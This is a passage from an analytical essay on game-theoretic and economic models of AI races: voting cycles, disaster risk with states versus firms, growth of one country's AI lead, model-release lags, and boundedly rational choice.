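
Disagreement inside a state can make its policy hard to predict, and can even leave the state with no consistent preference. This can happen when, for example, three bodies choose a country's AI policy by majority vote, with one vote each.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security agency | Sabotage | Race | Pause |
| Economics ministry | Race | Pause | Sabotage |
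| Legislature | Pause | Sabotage | Race |

The security agency cares most about stopping the rival, and the ministry wants the economic benefits of AI. The legislature thinks advanced AI is dangerous wherever it is built, so it would rather sabotage the rival's project than start a race.

The agency and the ministry prefer racing to pausing, the ministry and the legislature prefer pausing to sabotage, and the agency and the legislature prefer sabotage to racing. The state therefore prefers racing to pausing, pausing to sabotage, and sabotage to racing, each by two votes to one. Each body ranks the three options consistently, but the state has no utility function to maximise, because the function would have to give racing a higher number than pausing, pausing a higher number than sabotage, and sabotage a higher number than racing.

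A different voting rule can't solve the problem without creating another one. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. He set three conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how its members rank those two. No member can be a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's. Arrow proved that no rule can meet these conditions and also produce a consistent group ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings. Majority voting meets all three conditions but can produce cycles.

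Arrow's theorem doesn't establish how often cycles occur. If the legislature preferred racing to sabotage, racing would beat each of the other options by two votes to one, and the cycle would disappear. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting avoids cycles when the options can be arranged on a single scale so that each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Here the scale could run from pausing, through racing, to sabotage. The cycle arises because the legislature likes both ends of this scale better than the middle.

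Governments also have rules that force a decision. If the three bodies vote first on racing against pausing, and the winner then faces sabotage, they choose sabotage. If they vote first on pausing against sabotage, they end up racing. If they start with sabotage against racing, they end up pausing. The option introduced last always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting decides the policy. If the bodies vote strategically, the order still decides the result, but differently. If they start with racing against pausing, for example, they would settle on pausing to keep sabotage from winning the final vote.

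Other rules break the cycle. If every change of policy needs the consent of all three bodies, the state keeps its existing policy, because at least one body objects to each possible change. If the president or prime minister decides alone, the state's ranking is that person's ranking.

These rules allow a state to act as one, but the state may not have one set of interests. Two countries with identical agencies, ministries and legislatures could follow different policies because their committees vote in a different order. An analyst who saw one country race to develop AI and the other pause might wrongly conclude that the first valued AI more, and would then be surprised when a new committee chair reversed the policy.

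### Two states or six firms

The choice of actor can change a model's results. In the basic race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the disaster risk is 1 − μ/(en) for n teams with enmity e and maximum capability μ. Suppose e is 1 and μ is 1.5. If the teams are two states, the risk is 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. If each state instead contains three competing firms that choose their own safety levels, there are six teams and the risk is 1 − 1.5/6, or 75%.

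The risk triples because each firm has only a one-in-six chance of winning, compared with one in two for each state, so a firm loses less by making a win more dangerous. States stop cutting safety at a level of 0.75, while firms cut it to 0.25.

But this comparison probably overstates the effect of dividing the states into firms. With an enmity of 1 between all six firms, each considers a domestic rival's success as bad as a disaster. In reality, a firm's staff and investors might share in the national benefits of that success, and they might fear a foreign victory much more.

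Suppose instead that firms don't mind losing to a firm from their own country, but consider a foreign victory as bad as a disaster. When a firm wins because it cut its safety slightly, the rival it overtakes is equally likely to be any of the other five, three of which are foreign. The average enmity is therefore 0.6, so the safety level is 1.5/(0.6 × 6), or about 0.42, and the disaster risk is 58%. If the enmity between firms in the same country is 0.5 instead of 0, the risk is 69%.

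Now suppose that each government sets one safety level for its three firms and cares only about whether its country wins without a disaster. The risk stays at 58% instead of returning to the 25% found with one project per country. With three firms each, both countries are likely to have a strong contender, so their best firms tend to be more closely matched than two single projects would be. This makes a small cut in safety 1.8 times as likely to change which country wins. Each country has a one-in-two chance of winning anyway, so the gain and loss from a small cut are equal when 1.8s/1.5 = 0.5, which again gives a safety level s of about 0.42.

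| Who chooses the safety levels | Projects | Safety level | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states with one project each | 2 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Two governments with three firms each | 6 | 0.42 | 58% |
| Six firms, hostile only to foreign firms | 6 | 0.42 | 58% |
| Six firms, all hostile to one another | 6 | 0.25 | 75% |

About 33 of the 50 percentage points between the two original results come from having more projects, and 17 come from rivalry within each country. A government could remove the 17 points by making its firms follow a common policy. To remove the other 33, each government would have to merge its firms into a single project, assuming that a merged project's capability was as random as one firm's. If the governments could enforce a treaty requiring complete precautions, they could remove the risk entirely without merging any firms.

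The size of the difference also depends on μ, which measures how much capability matters in the race. If μ is 2, the risk is zero with two states and 67% with six mutually hostile firms. If μ is 6 or more, the risk is zero in both cases, so treating states or firms as the actors gives the same result.

The right number of actors can depend on whose decision the analyst wants to predict. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could reassure rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Private companies lead American AI development, but the paper focuses on the government, partly because foreign governments may see the two as closely linked even if they are not. It cites research on Chinese military writers who connected the work of DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, with American state power. A model of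 China's fears could therefore treat the United States as one actor, but a model of how carefully American companies test their systems should not.

### When the assumption is safe

Treating a state or a firm as one actor is safest over a short period. Many models of signalling between states assume that a state's intentions don't change, but Patell and Guest point out that officials leave and that those who stay can change their minds. A rival might therefore learn little about the next government from a leader's promise of restraint, even a sincere one. An analyst can reasonably treat a state as one actor during a two-week crisis under one leader. Over ten years, the analyst also needs a reason to think that later leaders will want the same things.

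A state or firm is also easier to treat as one actor when it has a clear chain of command, especially if the model predicts a decision rather than how people carry it out. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy could decide on a blockade, but the Navy had its own plan for running one. Likewise, a single-actor model might correctly predict that a government will order its laboratories to pause, but wrongly predict that they will all stop.

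A shared threat can bring officials' preferences closer together, but only if they agree on what the threat is. In the missile crisis, Kennedy's defence secretary at first argued that the missiles made little difference to the military balance, while the military chiefs saw a chance to remove Cuba's communist government. Allison chose a crisis because a small group facing a grave danger should fit the rational policy model especially well, and he still found divisions that the model leaves out. Putnam cites a study by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found that in half of the international crises they examined, top decision-makers were divided.

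Treating a state as one actor works better for studying relations between states than for studying who rules within them. Researchers can reasonably use a model with two unitary states to study whether one country's lead over the other will grow, as long as disputes inside each country don't much affect how fast it develops AI. They can't use it to study whether a president, a general or a company's executives will use AI to take control. If a small group did take control, the state might become more unified and fit the model better, but the model would show no change in who held power.

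## How does the expected speed of concentration change when capabilities can grow, spread or decay?

Even when it is reasonable to treat two countries as single actors, the size of one country's AI lead isn't enough to predict how fast power will concentrate, or whether it will concentrate at all. A country that is 20% ahead might be level with its rival in ten years if the rival can copy its technology, or many times richer than its rival if its lead helps it build better AI and more data centres.

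Sytsma illustrates this with four imagined futures. In each, the leader has the same head start for six months, and the paths are identical at first. After 20 years, the two economies are back at parity in one future, a limited income gap remains in another, and the gap is enormous in the other two. An observer who measured only the early lead couldn't have predicted which future would follow.

### Three gaps that feed one another

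Sytsma's model tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower. The technology gap, Δx, measures how much better the leader's technology is. The deployment gap, Δz, measures how much more productive work AI does in the leader's economy. The hardware gap, Δh, measures the leader's extra capacity to run AI, including chips, data centres and energy.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice the follower's level, and 4.6 means it has 100 times that level. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so when a gap grows from 0.69 to 1.39, the leader goes from twice the follower's level to four times.

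Three equations give the yearly change in each gap. Their letters are unrelated to the same letters in the race models.

dΔx/dt = φ + λxΔx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start, which fades after a set period.

In the first equation, λx is the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. It is negative if the follower catches up by copying, and positive if better AI helps the leader improve its AI even faster, known as an intelligence explosion. β measures learning by doing, since a country that uses AI widely gains data and experience that improve its technology. Only systems that are running provide this experience, so β multiplies the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps.

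In the second equation, ρ measures how strongly better technology speeds up deployment. The parameter λz is negative because the leader runs out of new uses for AI while the follower adopts old ones. The term with τ slows deployment that has outgrown the available hardware.

In the third, Δy is the income gap and μ measures how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware. The parameter λh is negative because the follower builds its own chips and data centres.

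The income gap is Δx + Δz if hardware is plentiful, investment responds quickly, and capital costs the same in both economies. If hardware is plentiful but investment responds slowly, only 70% of that gap appears at first. The rest follows as the leader builds up capital, so slow investment can only delay a growing gap.

### One lead under three feedback strengths

Suppose that hardware is plentiful, investment is fast, the head start is over and both λx and λz are −0.2. Without any feedback between technology and deployment, each gap would halve in about three and a half years. Suppose also that β and ρ are equal. Adding the first two equations then gives

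d(Δx + Δz)/dt = (β − 0.2)(Δx + Δz).

The income gap therefore grows if β is above 0.2 and shrinks if it is below. In the table, both gaps start at 0.1, so the leader's income is initially 22% higher than the follower's.

| β and ρ | What happens to the gap | Income ratio after 5 years | Time until the leader is 100 times richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Halves in about 7 years | 1.13 | Never |
| 0.3 | Doubles in about 7 years | 1.39 | 31 years |
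| 0.9 | Doubles in about 1 year | About 750 | 4.5 years |

The same lead can disappear, grow over a generation or become overwhelming within five years, depending on β and ρ. An analyst who knew nothing about these parameters couldn't tell which outcome to expect, even with a perfect measurement of the lead.

When the two parameters differ, a lead grows without any self-improving AI if

βρ > λxλz.

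The left side is the strength of the loop in which deployment improves technology and better technology increases deployment. The right side is the combined strength of the forces that close the two gaps. Because the condition depends on a product, a strong effect in one part of the loop can make up for a weak effect in the other. For example, with both decay rates at −0.2, a country that learns little from deployment (β = 0.1) still widens its lead if better technology spreads through its economy fast enough (ρ above 0.4).

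Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself mean rapid concentration. If β and ρ are both 0.21, the lead grows but takes 69 years to double, and if they are both 0.19, it takes 69 years to halve. An analyst with a 20-year horizon would barely notice the difference, although the lead eventually becomes a decisive economic advantage in the first case and shrinks towards parity in the second.

### Scarce hardware can protect the leader

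A shortage of chips might seem to help the follower, because it stops the leader from deploying AI as fast as it would like. But hardware costs money, and the leader has more of it. With fast investment and scarce hardware, Sytsma finds that a lead can grow without self-improving AI if

βμ > λx(λh + μ).

Here the leader earns more, buys more hardware, runs more AI and learns from running it. Suppose λx and λh are both −0.2 and β is 1, the highest value he considers. The lead then grows only if μ is above about 0.033. On his scale, that means spending roughly 3% of national output a year on AI infrastructure. He estimates that global spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025 ran at an annual rate of about $410 billion, or 0.4% of world output. His highest value of μ, 0.1, corresponds to wartime spending.

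So this route to dominance depends on how much governments and companies choose to invest, and a follower can affect it by investing more itself or by restricting the leader's supplies.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each run covered 20 simulated years, with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and either fast or slow investment. He counted how many runs were heading back towards parity, how many were diverging, and how many of the diverging runs reached a 100-fold income gap. Two economies that start with equal incomes reach such a gap in 20 years if the leader's annual growth rate is about 26 percentage points higher.

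The shortest and longest head starts gave these results.

| Head start | Investment | Returning to parity | Diverging, but below 100-fold | 100-fold gap by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start hardly changes how many runs diverge, but the diverging runs reach extreme gaps sooner because they grow from a larger base. Slow investment also mainly affects timing. In the middle column, the leader's average income after 20 years is only about 1.3 times the follower's, so people living through many of the runs that count as diverging wouldn't see the leader as dominant.

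Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx, meaning that the technology gap fed its own growth. Another 80 reached it through reinvestment in hardware, and 2 through the loop between technology and deployment alone. That loop is rare partly because deployment usually outgrows the hardware, after which reinvestment takes over. The runs with a positive λx took about 10 years on average to reach the 100-fold gap, and the others usually took longer.

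Sytsma also tested two ways the follower could respond after the leader had become five times richer. The first, which he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, slows its research and makes it harder to turn income into hardware. The second, ecosystem containment, limits the adoption of the leader's AI in other countries. The table gives the share of runs in which each response prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20.

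| Response | Positive λx | Negative λx |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, medium strength | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, high strength | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, medium strength | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, high strength | 0.8% | 19.3% |

He concludes that policies effective against slow accumulation may fail against an intelligence explosion, and that a follower gains more by acting early than by acting forcefully later. The last column is based on only about 80 runs, though.

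The weak results against a positive λx also depend on how strong he assumes the policies are. Medium-strength denial lowers λx by 0.04. His positive values run up to 0.5, so this makes λx negative in only 8% of positive draws. High-strength denial lowers λx by 0.06, which makes it negative in 12%. These figures are close to the 6.2% and 11.5% success rates in the table, although the runs that reached a 100-fold gap aren't a representative sample of the positive draws. A policy that cut λx by 0.3 would probably do much better, but we can't learn from the model whether any real policy could do that.

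### How far the shares reflect the chosen ranges

The share of diverging runs depends heavily on the range for λx. Sytsma draws λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws are positive. His draws of λz are all negative, so a positive λx makes λxλz negative and therefore smaller than βρ, which is never negative. Every draw with a positive λx thus diverges when hardware is plentiful, even if the leader learns nothing from deployment. With his ranges for λh and μ, these draws also all diverge when hardware is scarce.

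About 79% of all runs diverged. Positive values of λx account for 62.5 of those 79 percentage points, a figure we can calculate without running simulations.

The share of extreme outcomes also depends on this range. We expect about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs to have a positive λx, and 1,942 of these (about 78%) reached a 100-fold gap. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, 82 did (about 5.5%). If we keep these rates and change only the probability that λx is positive, the overall results change as follows.

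| Probability that λx is positive | Diverging runs | Runs with a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 5% |
| 10% | 49% | 13% |
| 62.5% (as simulated) | 79% | 51% |
| 90% | 94% | 70% |

Extreme dominance therefore occurs in roughly one run in eight if an intelligence explosion is assumed to be unlikely, and in more than two-thirds of runs if it is assumed to be almost certain. The probability of an explosion is an input to the simulation, so the results can't show which assumption is right.

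The two ends of the range also rest on different kinds of evidence. The negative end comes from studies of how fast research loses its value, whose central estimate is 15% a year. For the positive end, Sytsma starts from recent software progress, which doubles AI's effective computing power about every six months, or 1.4 log units a year. He assumes that automated research makes this progress four times as fast for the leader, an increase of three times the original rate. He also assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that the follower cannot get a quarter of the speed-up. The result is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. If the follower were missing only a twentieth of the speed-up, the result would be about 0.1.

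This calculation also gives the yearly increase in the technology gap, whereas λx must be multiplied by the gap to get that increase. The two are equal only when the gap is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. A gap that started at 0.5 and grew by 0.5 a year would reach 5.5 after ten years, a ratio of about 245. With a λx of 0.5 and no other effects, the gap would instead reach 74, which no economy could approach. The upper end of the range therefore makes late divergence much faster than the evidence supports.

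The results also depend on the ranges for β and ρ, which both run from 0 to 1. Sytsma acknowledges that he has no empirical precedent for either. With both decay rates at −0.2, about 83% of random pairs of β and ρ satisfy the condition for a growing lead. If the ranges ran from 0 to 0.2 instead, no pair would satisfy it.

His robustness checks don't test this, because none of them changes how often λx is positive. He varies the 100-fold threshold, capital's share of income and the rate at which capital wears out, and the results barely move. He says the results aren't forecasts, but he also describes decisive outcomes as "common but not universal" in the simulations, and how common they are depends largely on the choice of range. The conditions for a growing lead hold whatever the probabilities are.

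### When the rates themselves change

Sytsma's model keeps the rates of growth, spread and decay constant. In the example with β and ρ at 0.9, the leader is about 750 times richer after five years, and after ten the ratio has 96 digits. No economy can grow like that, so the equations can describe only the early part of a divergence.

One possible correction is to assume that catching up gets easier as the gap widens, because the follower has more to copy. In a footnote, Sytsma notes that this would make divergence less common and would turn endless growth into a very large but finite gap. Suppose β and ρ are 0.3, the two gaps are equal and each decay rate is 0.2 plus k times the gap. The gaps then stop growing when they reach 0.1/k. The leader ends up about 55 times richer if k is 0.05, and about 7 times richer if k is 0.1. Nobody has measured k, and it has almost no effect when gaps are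 small, so early data on a lead would be of little use for predicting where it will stop.

Other changes could favour the leader, such as the rise in β that Sytsma considers possible. With both decay rates at −0.2 and ρ at 0.1, a lead shrinks while β is below 0.4 and grows when it is above. If β rose past 0.4, a lead that had been shrinking for years could start to grow, with no change in policy on either side. Sytsma also mentions that new hardware bottlenecks could replace old ones, and that breakthroughs could cause sudden jumps that smooth equations leave out. Resistance to deployment inside a country could also change the rates.

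For this reason he advises governments to track the rates as well as the lead. They could measure how fast deployment is growing, how much income goes into new hardware and how much systems improve through use.

### Can one country outgrow all the others?

Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers a stronger claim than Sytsma's, that one country could come to produce nearly all of the world's output. If two countries both grow by 3% a year, the ratio of their outputs stays the same. But if AI can replace workers, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output. Its growth rate may then rise as its economy gets larger, so the bigger country grows faster.

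The essay models this as Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's initial output. Suppose k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. After 40 years their outputs are 10 and about 1.7, and after 49 years they are 100 and about 2. The first country started with twice the output of the second and ended with about 50 times as much, although both follow the same law of growth.

Trade weakens this argument. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded with one another, they would form the larger economy and outgrow the United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Forethought thinks a country that leads in AI could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies already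 produce more than half.

The objection Forethought takes most seriously is diffusion. Other countries can copy technologies that the leader has to discover. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. Many of the new robots would therefore probably be built outside the United States and would go on to build more there. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to block many profitable sales. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion.

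This conclusion depends on treating the country as one actor. A country with competing AI companies and voters who value trade with other democracies is less likely to make such an effort. Forethought suggests that a small group that had seized power might make it, in which case concentration within a country would speed up concentration between countries. The United States and its allies could also extend their existing chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian states.

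Forethought also considers whether a single company could do it. A company might coordinate better than a country, but it would need to own more than half of the world's physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months before a rival matched its AI, its machines would have to double every month. The essay cites an estimate that they would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, the company would have less than $2 trillion after nine months. An update to the essay says that faster doubling now seems more plausible, because a burst of rapid software progress would already have made the AI more capable.

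A lead could also become permanent after it had stopped growing. Others would catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. But if the leader had used its lead to claim most of the energy and materials in the solar system, it would keep them even after its technology had spread. Forethought is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could claim more than 60% of those resources.

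### Does copying speed up along with progress?

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that an AI project could gain a decisive lead without a sudden jump in capability. It assumes that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo argues that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world. At the higher speeds, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage. He gave at least a 30% chance that one AI project would gain the ability to dominate the world in this way.

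He also explains how a project could pull ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Suppose project A makes 12 innovations a year and project B makes 10, and both keep them secret. Everyone else makes 100 a year and publishes them. After five years, A can use 560 innovations and B 550. A's lead grows by 2 a year, although A makes only about a tenth of all innovations.

A few months later, Kokotajlo decided that one of his main arguments was "importantly flawed", as he put it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. One problem with the argument is that a lead measured in time shrinks if everybody speeds up. A follower that needs a year to reach the leader's current position needs only about five weeks if its research becomes ten times as fast. The leader therefore has to widen its lead in capabilities to stay a year ahead.

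Kokotajlo still defends a separate argument about diffusion, that leaks and spying depend on people and so won't become 10 or 100 times as fast just because AI research does. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet Union took four more years than the United States to build a bomb. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thinks an AI project leaks less than a whole economy.

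In the comments on *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the version of the Forethought essay on the forum LessWrong, Davidson asks Kokotajlo why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since a copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo imagines followers whose human engineers try to take apart products designed by superintelligent AI, while Davidson imagines followers with capable AI of their own. Kokotajlo accepts that copying might speed up almost as much as invention if both sides had similar AI.

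The slowest example above sets β and ρ at 0.1 and both decay rates at −0.2. If AI makes the loop between technology and deployment ten times as fast, the outcome under Sytsma's equations depends on how much faster diffusion becomes.

| Speed-up in diffusion | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|
| None | Doubles in about 10 months |
| 4 times | Doubles in about 3.5 years |
| 5 times | Stays the same |
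| 10 times | Halves in about 8 months |

If diffusion speeds up as much as progress does, the countries just converge sooner, but otherwise a lead that would have faded grows instead. We can't predict which will happen from the historical rates at which technologies spread, because people did both the inventing and the copying.

They still disagree on two other questions. Davidson expects followers to get AI about as good as the leader's once the burst of software progress ends, and thinks they may still have years to build factories. Kokotajlo expects industry to grow so fast that a leader six months ahead could have most of the useful physical capital by the time followers catch up. Davidson also thinks firms such as ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for producing advanced chips, could demand a large share of the profits, because a leader that refused to pay would lose time replacing them.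 Kokotajlo thinks superintelligent AI could find ways around them. Neither has direct evidence on how fast factories run by such AI could multiply.

### The inventor may not gain the most

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a historical reason to pay more attention to deployment. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that industrial revolutions changed the balance of power mainly because general-purpose technologies spread across whole economies. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States gained more by using machine tools widely, partly because it trained more mechanical engineers. Japan later led in parts of the electronics industry but did not overtake the United States economically.

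This could reverse the effect of a technology lead. Suppose country A's technology gap over country B is 0.2, but B uses AI more widely, so A's deployment gap is −0.3. With plentiful hardware and fast investment, A's income gap is −0.1, so it is about 10% poorer than B. If β and ρ are 0.3 and both decay rates are −0.2, B's income lead then grows. B also learns more from using AI, and it takes the technology lead after about 2.7 years.

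Sytsma's simulations can't produce this result, because the leader never starts behind in technology, deployment or hardware. They therefore leave out the situation that matters most to Ding, where one country invents a technology and another benefits from it. Ding's evidence is also limited, because it comes from a few industrial revolutions that took decades and in which people had to learn to use each new technology. If AI systems could install themselves and train their own users, a shortage of engineers would matter less.

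Market structure can also give firms with equally good models different amounts of economic power. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra describe fierce competition among the developers of large AI models, but also economies of scale that could concentrate the market later. A model costs a great deal to train but can then serve many customers. If training costs $1 billion, that comes to $10 per customer for a firm with 100 million customers and $100 per customer for a firm with 10 million. The smaller firm might therefore be unable to match the larger one's price, even if its model were just as good.

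Korinek and Vipra also worry about firms that control several stages of production. A company that owns both a leading model and the cloud service its rivals depend on could keep its position even if its model fell behind. This concentration differs from the kind in Sytsma's model, which assumes competitive markets inside each economy. A country could therefore lose its lead over other countries while one firm gained more control of the domestic market.

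### How long have leads in AI models lasted?

So far, leads in the quality of released models have been short. OpenAI's GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and about a year later Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests. Forethought thinks OpenAI's announcement alone, with its graph of how performance rose with computing power, made such models much easier to reproduce.

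The research group Epoch AI has measured how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. In 2024, it found that the best open-weight models matched closed models' benchmark results after 5 to 22 months. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average lag at about three months. The methods differ, so the figures don't show how much the lag shrank, but neither suggests that a developer could keep others from reaching its level of performance for many years. Both figures cover only released models, and a firm may have a better one it hasn't released.

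This record counts against any forecast that assumes today's lead in model quality will stay the same for five years. It is weaker evidence against Kokotajlo and Davidson, because a lag of a few months could mean a much larger gap if progress sped up. When effective computing power doubles every six months, a three-month lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of 1.4. If it doubled every six weeks, the same lag would put the leader ahead by a factor of 4. The lag might shrink as copying sped up, but we can't determine whether it would from measurements made before the acceleration.

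Leads in computing power can last longer than leads in models. Suppose two countries have equally good models, but one can run five million copies and the other only one million. The first has five times as many AI workers, and the second can't close that gap by downloading better software. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. In his simulations, a hardware gap takes about 2 to 7 years to halve if nothing else affects it.

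Deployment can also lag because firms have to reorganise work around AI, regulators have to approve some uses, and customers have to trust the results. As a guide to how long deployment gaps last, Sytsma uses smartphones, which took about four years to go from 10% to 50% adoption. In a companion post that discusses DeepSeek-R1, Sytsma argues that countries can converge in the capability of their best models without converging in economic results.

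Trade could narrow the deployment gap faster than the hardware gap. A German manufacturer can use an AI system that runs in an American data centre, so Germany's factories might become as productive as American ones while Germany still has far fewer chips. But the American supplier could raise its prices, and the American government could cut off access, so two countries with similar incomes could still have very different amounts of power over each other.

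## What changes when decision-makers do not optimise?

How fast a lead grows depends partly on how much firms and governments choose to invest and how much risk they accept. Economists who assume that each player picks its best option defend the assumption more often by arguing that competition removes firms that choose badly than by claiming that executives solve equations.

### Can competition replace calculation?

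The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that a firm in an uncertain world can't know which choice will bring the highest profit. But firms that lose money close, and firms that make money survive and attract imitators, whether they planned well or were lucky. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict where the remaining travellers will be, although none of them planned the route. Milton Friedman later used a similar argument to defend unrealistic assumptions in general.

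Selection by competition needs many firms and many rounds. Suppose 1,000 firms follow a careful rule and 1,000 follow a careless one, and that 10% of the careful firms and 20% of the careless ones fail each year. Careful firms make up 53% of the survivors after one year, 76% after ten and 97% after thirty. With only three firms of each kind, there is a 37% chance that none fails in the first year, which would leave the mix of firms unchanged.

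Irreversible outcomes are a bigger problem. Suppose a careless AI company grows faster than its rivals but has a 5% chance each year of causing a disaster that ends the whole industry. It has about a 60% chance of going ten years without a disaster, and in that time it outgrows the others and some of them copy it. If the disaster does happen, it destroys the careful companies too, so no company is left to learn from it.

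Alchian also pointed out that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, not as well as possible. With few competitors, that can lead firms away from the Nash equilibrium. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) describes a simulated market in which language models run the firms, each firm chooses how much to produce, and total output sets the price. The models produced less than the Nash equilibrium predicts, which sometimes pushed the price to about twice the Nash level, and they generally earned more than Nash profits. Competition for profit would favour these firms over ones that played the equilibrium.

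Alchian's argument therefore works best for choices that many firms make repeatedly and can quickly correct, such as what to charge for an AI service. It gives little reason to expect a good choice about whether to race to AGI, a decision that a few companies and governments might make only once.

### Good enough, and better more often

Herbert Simon proposed a different account of choice in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), in which a decision-maker sets a target, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. Simon later called this satisficing. The target rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

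A satisficing AI company might aim to stay six months ahead of its nearest rival. It would not react if its lead fell from twelve months to nine. At five months, it would start looking for ways to go faster and might take the first one it found, such as dropping a round of safety tests. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model with public information, by contrast, the leader takes a little more risk whenever its lead shrinks, unless the lead is still large enough for it to take full precautions. A race between satisficing companies could stay calm for years and then speed up suddenly, so an analyst who had seen only the calm years would underestimate the danger.

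Another approach keeps the options and payoffs of game theory but lets players make mistakes. In *Quantal Response Equilibria for Normal Form Games* (1995), Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey assume that players choose better options more often, but not always, and that each player takes the others' mistakes into account. In the most common version, called logit, a player with two options chooses to race with probability

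1/(1 + e^(−kd)),

where d is how much better racing is than pausing and k is the player's precision. At k = 0 the player chooses at random. As k grows, the player comes closer to always choosing the better option.

Suppose racing gives each of two firms a payoff 0.1 higher than pausing, whatever the other does. Perfect optimisers would both race. Under a logit choice rule with a precision of 5, each firm races with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 62%.

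| Precision | Each firm races | Both race | Exactly one races | Neither races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 62% | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| 20 | 88% | 78% | 21% | 1% |
| 50 | 99% | 99% | 1% | 0% |

At a precision of 5, the most likely outcome, with a 47% chance, is that one firm races while the other pauses. This remains the most likely outcome at any precision below about 6.9, where each firm races less than two-thirds of the time. Two otherwise equal firms would stay level if they optimised, but here one can take the lead despite starting with the same technology and money as the other. If that lead then improved its AI and paid for more data centres, as in Sytsma's diverging cases, a small mistake could lead to a large concentration of power.

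This matters less if firms can revise their choices. Suppose a firm gains one unit of progress over its rival in each year that it races alone. If the first choice binds both firms for ten years, there is a 47% chance of a ten-unit lead. If they choose again each year, their mistakes partly cancel, and the typical lead after ten years is about two units. Both figures assume that the firms make their mistakes independently. If the same news story or consultant always led both firms to the same decision, neither would ever race alone, so neither would gain a lead.

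Mistakes can also make racing more common. In the coordination game of the first section, where the shared cost of acceleration is 3, two optimising countries can both hold back. A country that expects its rival to accelerate with probability q does better by 3q − 1 if it accelerates, so it prefers to hold back only if q is below one-third. With a precision of 4, there is an equilibrium in which each country accelerates by mistake only about 2% of the time. With a precision of 3, that equilibrium disappears. Each country's mistakes give the other more reason to accelerate, until both accelerate more than 99% of the time.

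Nobody has measured how precisely AI companies or governments choose the option with the highest payoff, and any estimate would depend on the units in which payoffs are measured. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, without restrictions on the kinds of mistakes players make, quantal response equilibrium can fit any pattern of choices in a single game. Analysts should therefore use it to check whether a prediction still holds when players make some mistakes, and be cautious about claims that it explains past behaviour.

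### People in an AI race game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports an online experiment in which pairs of strangers played rival companies in a race. In each round, each player chose either a safe move, which advanced them 1 step, or an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5 steps. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds.

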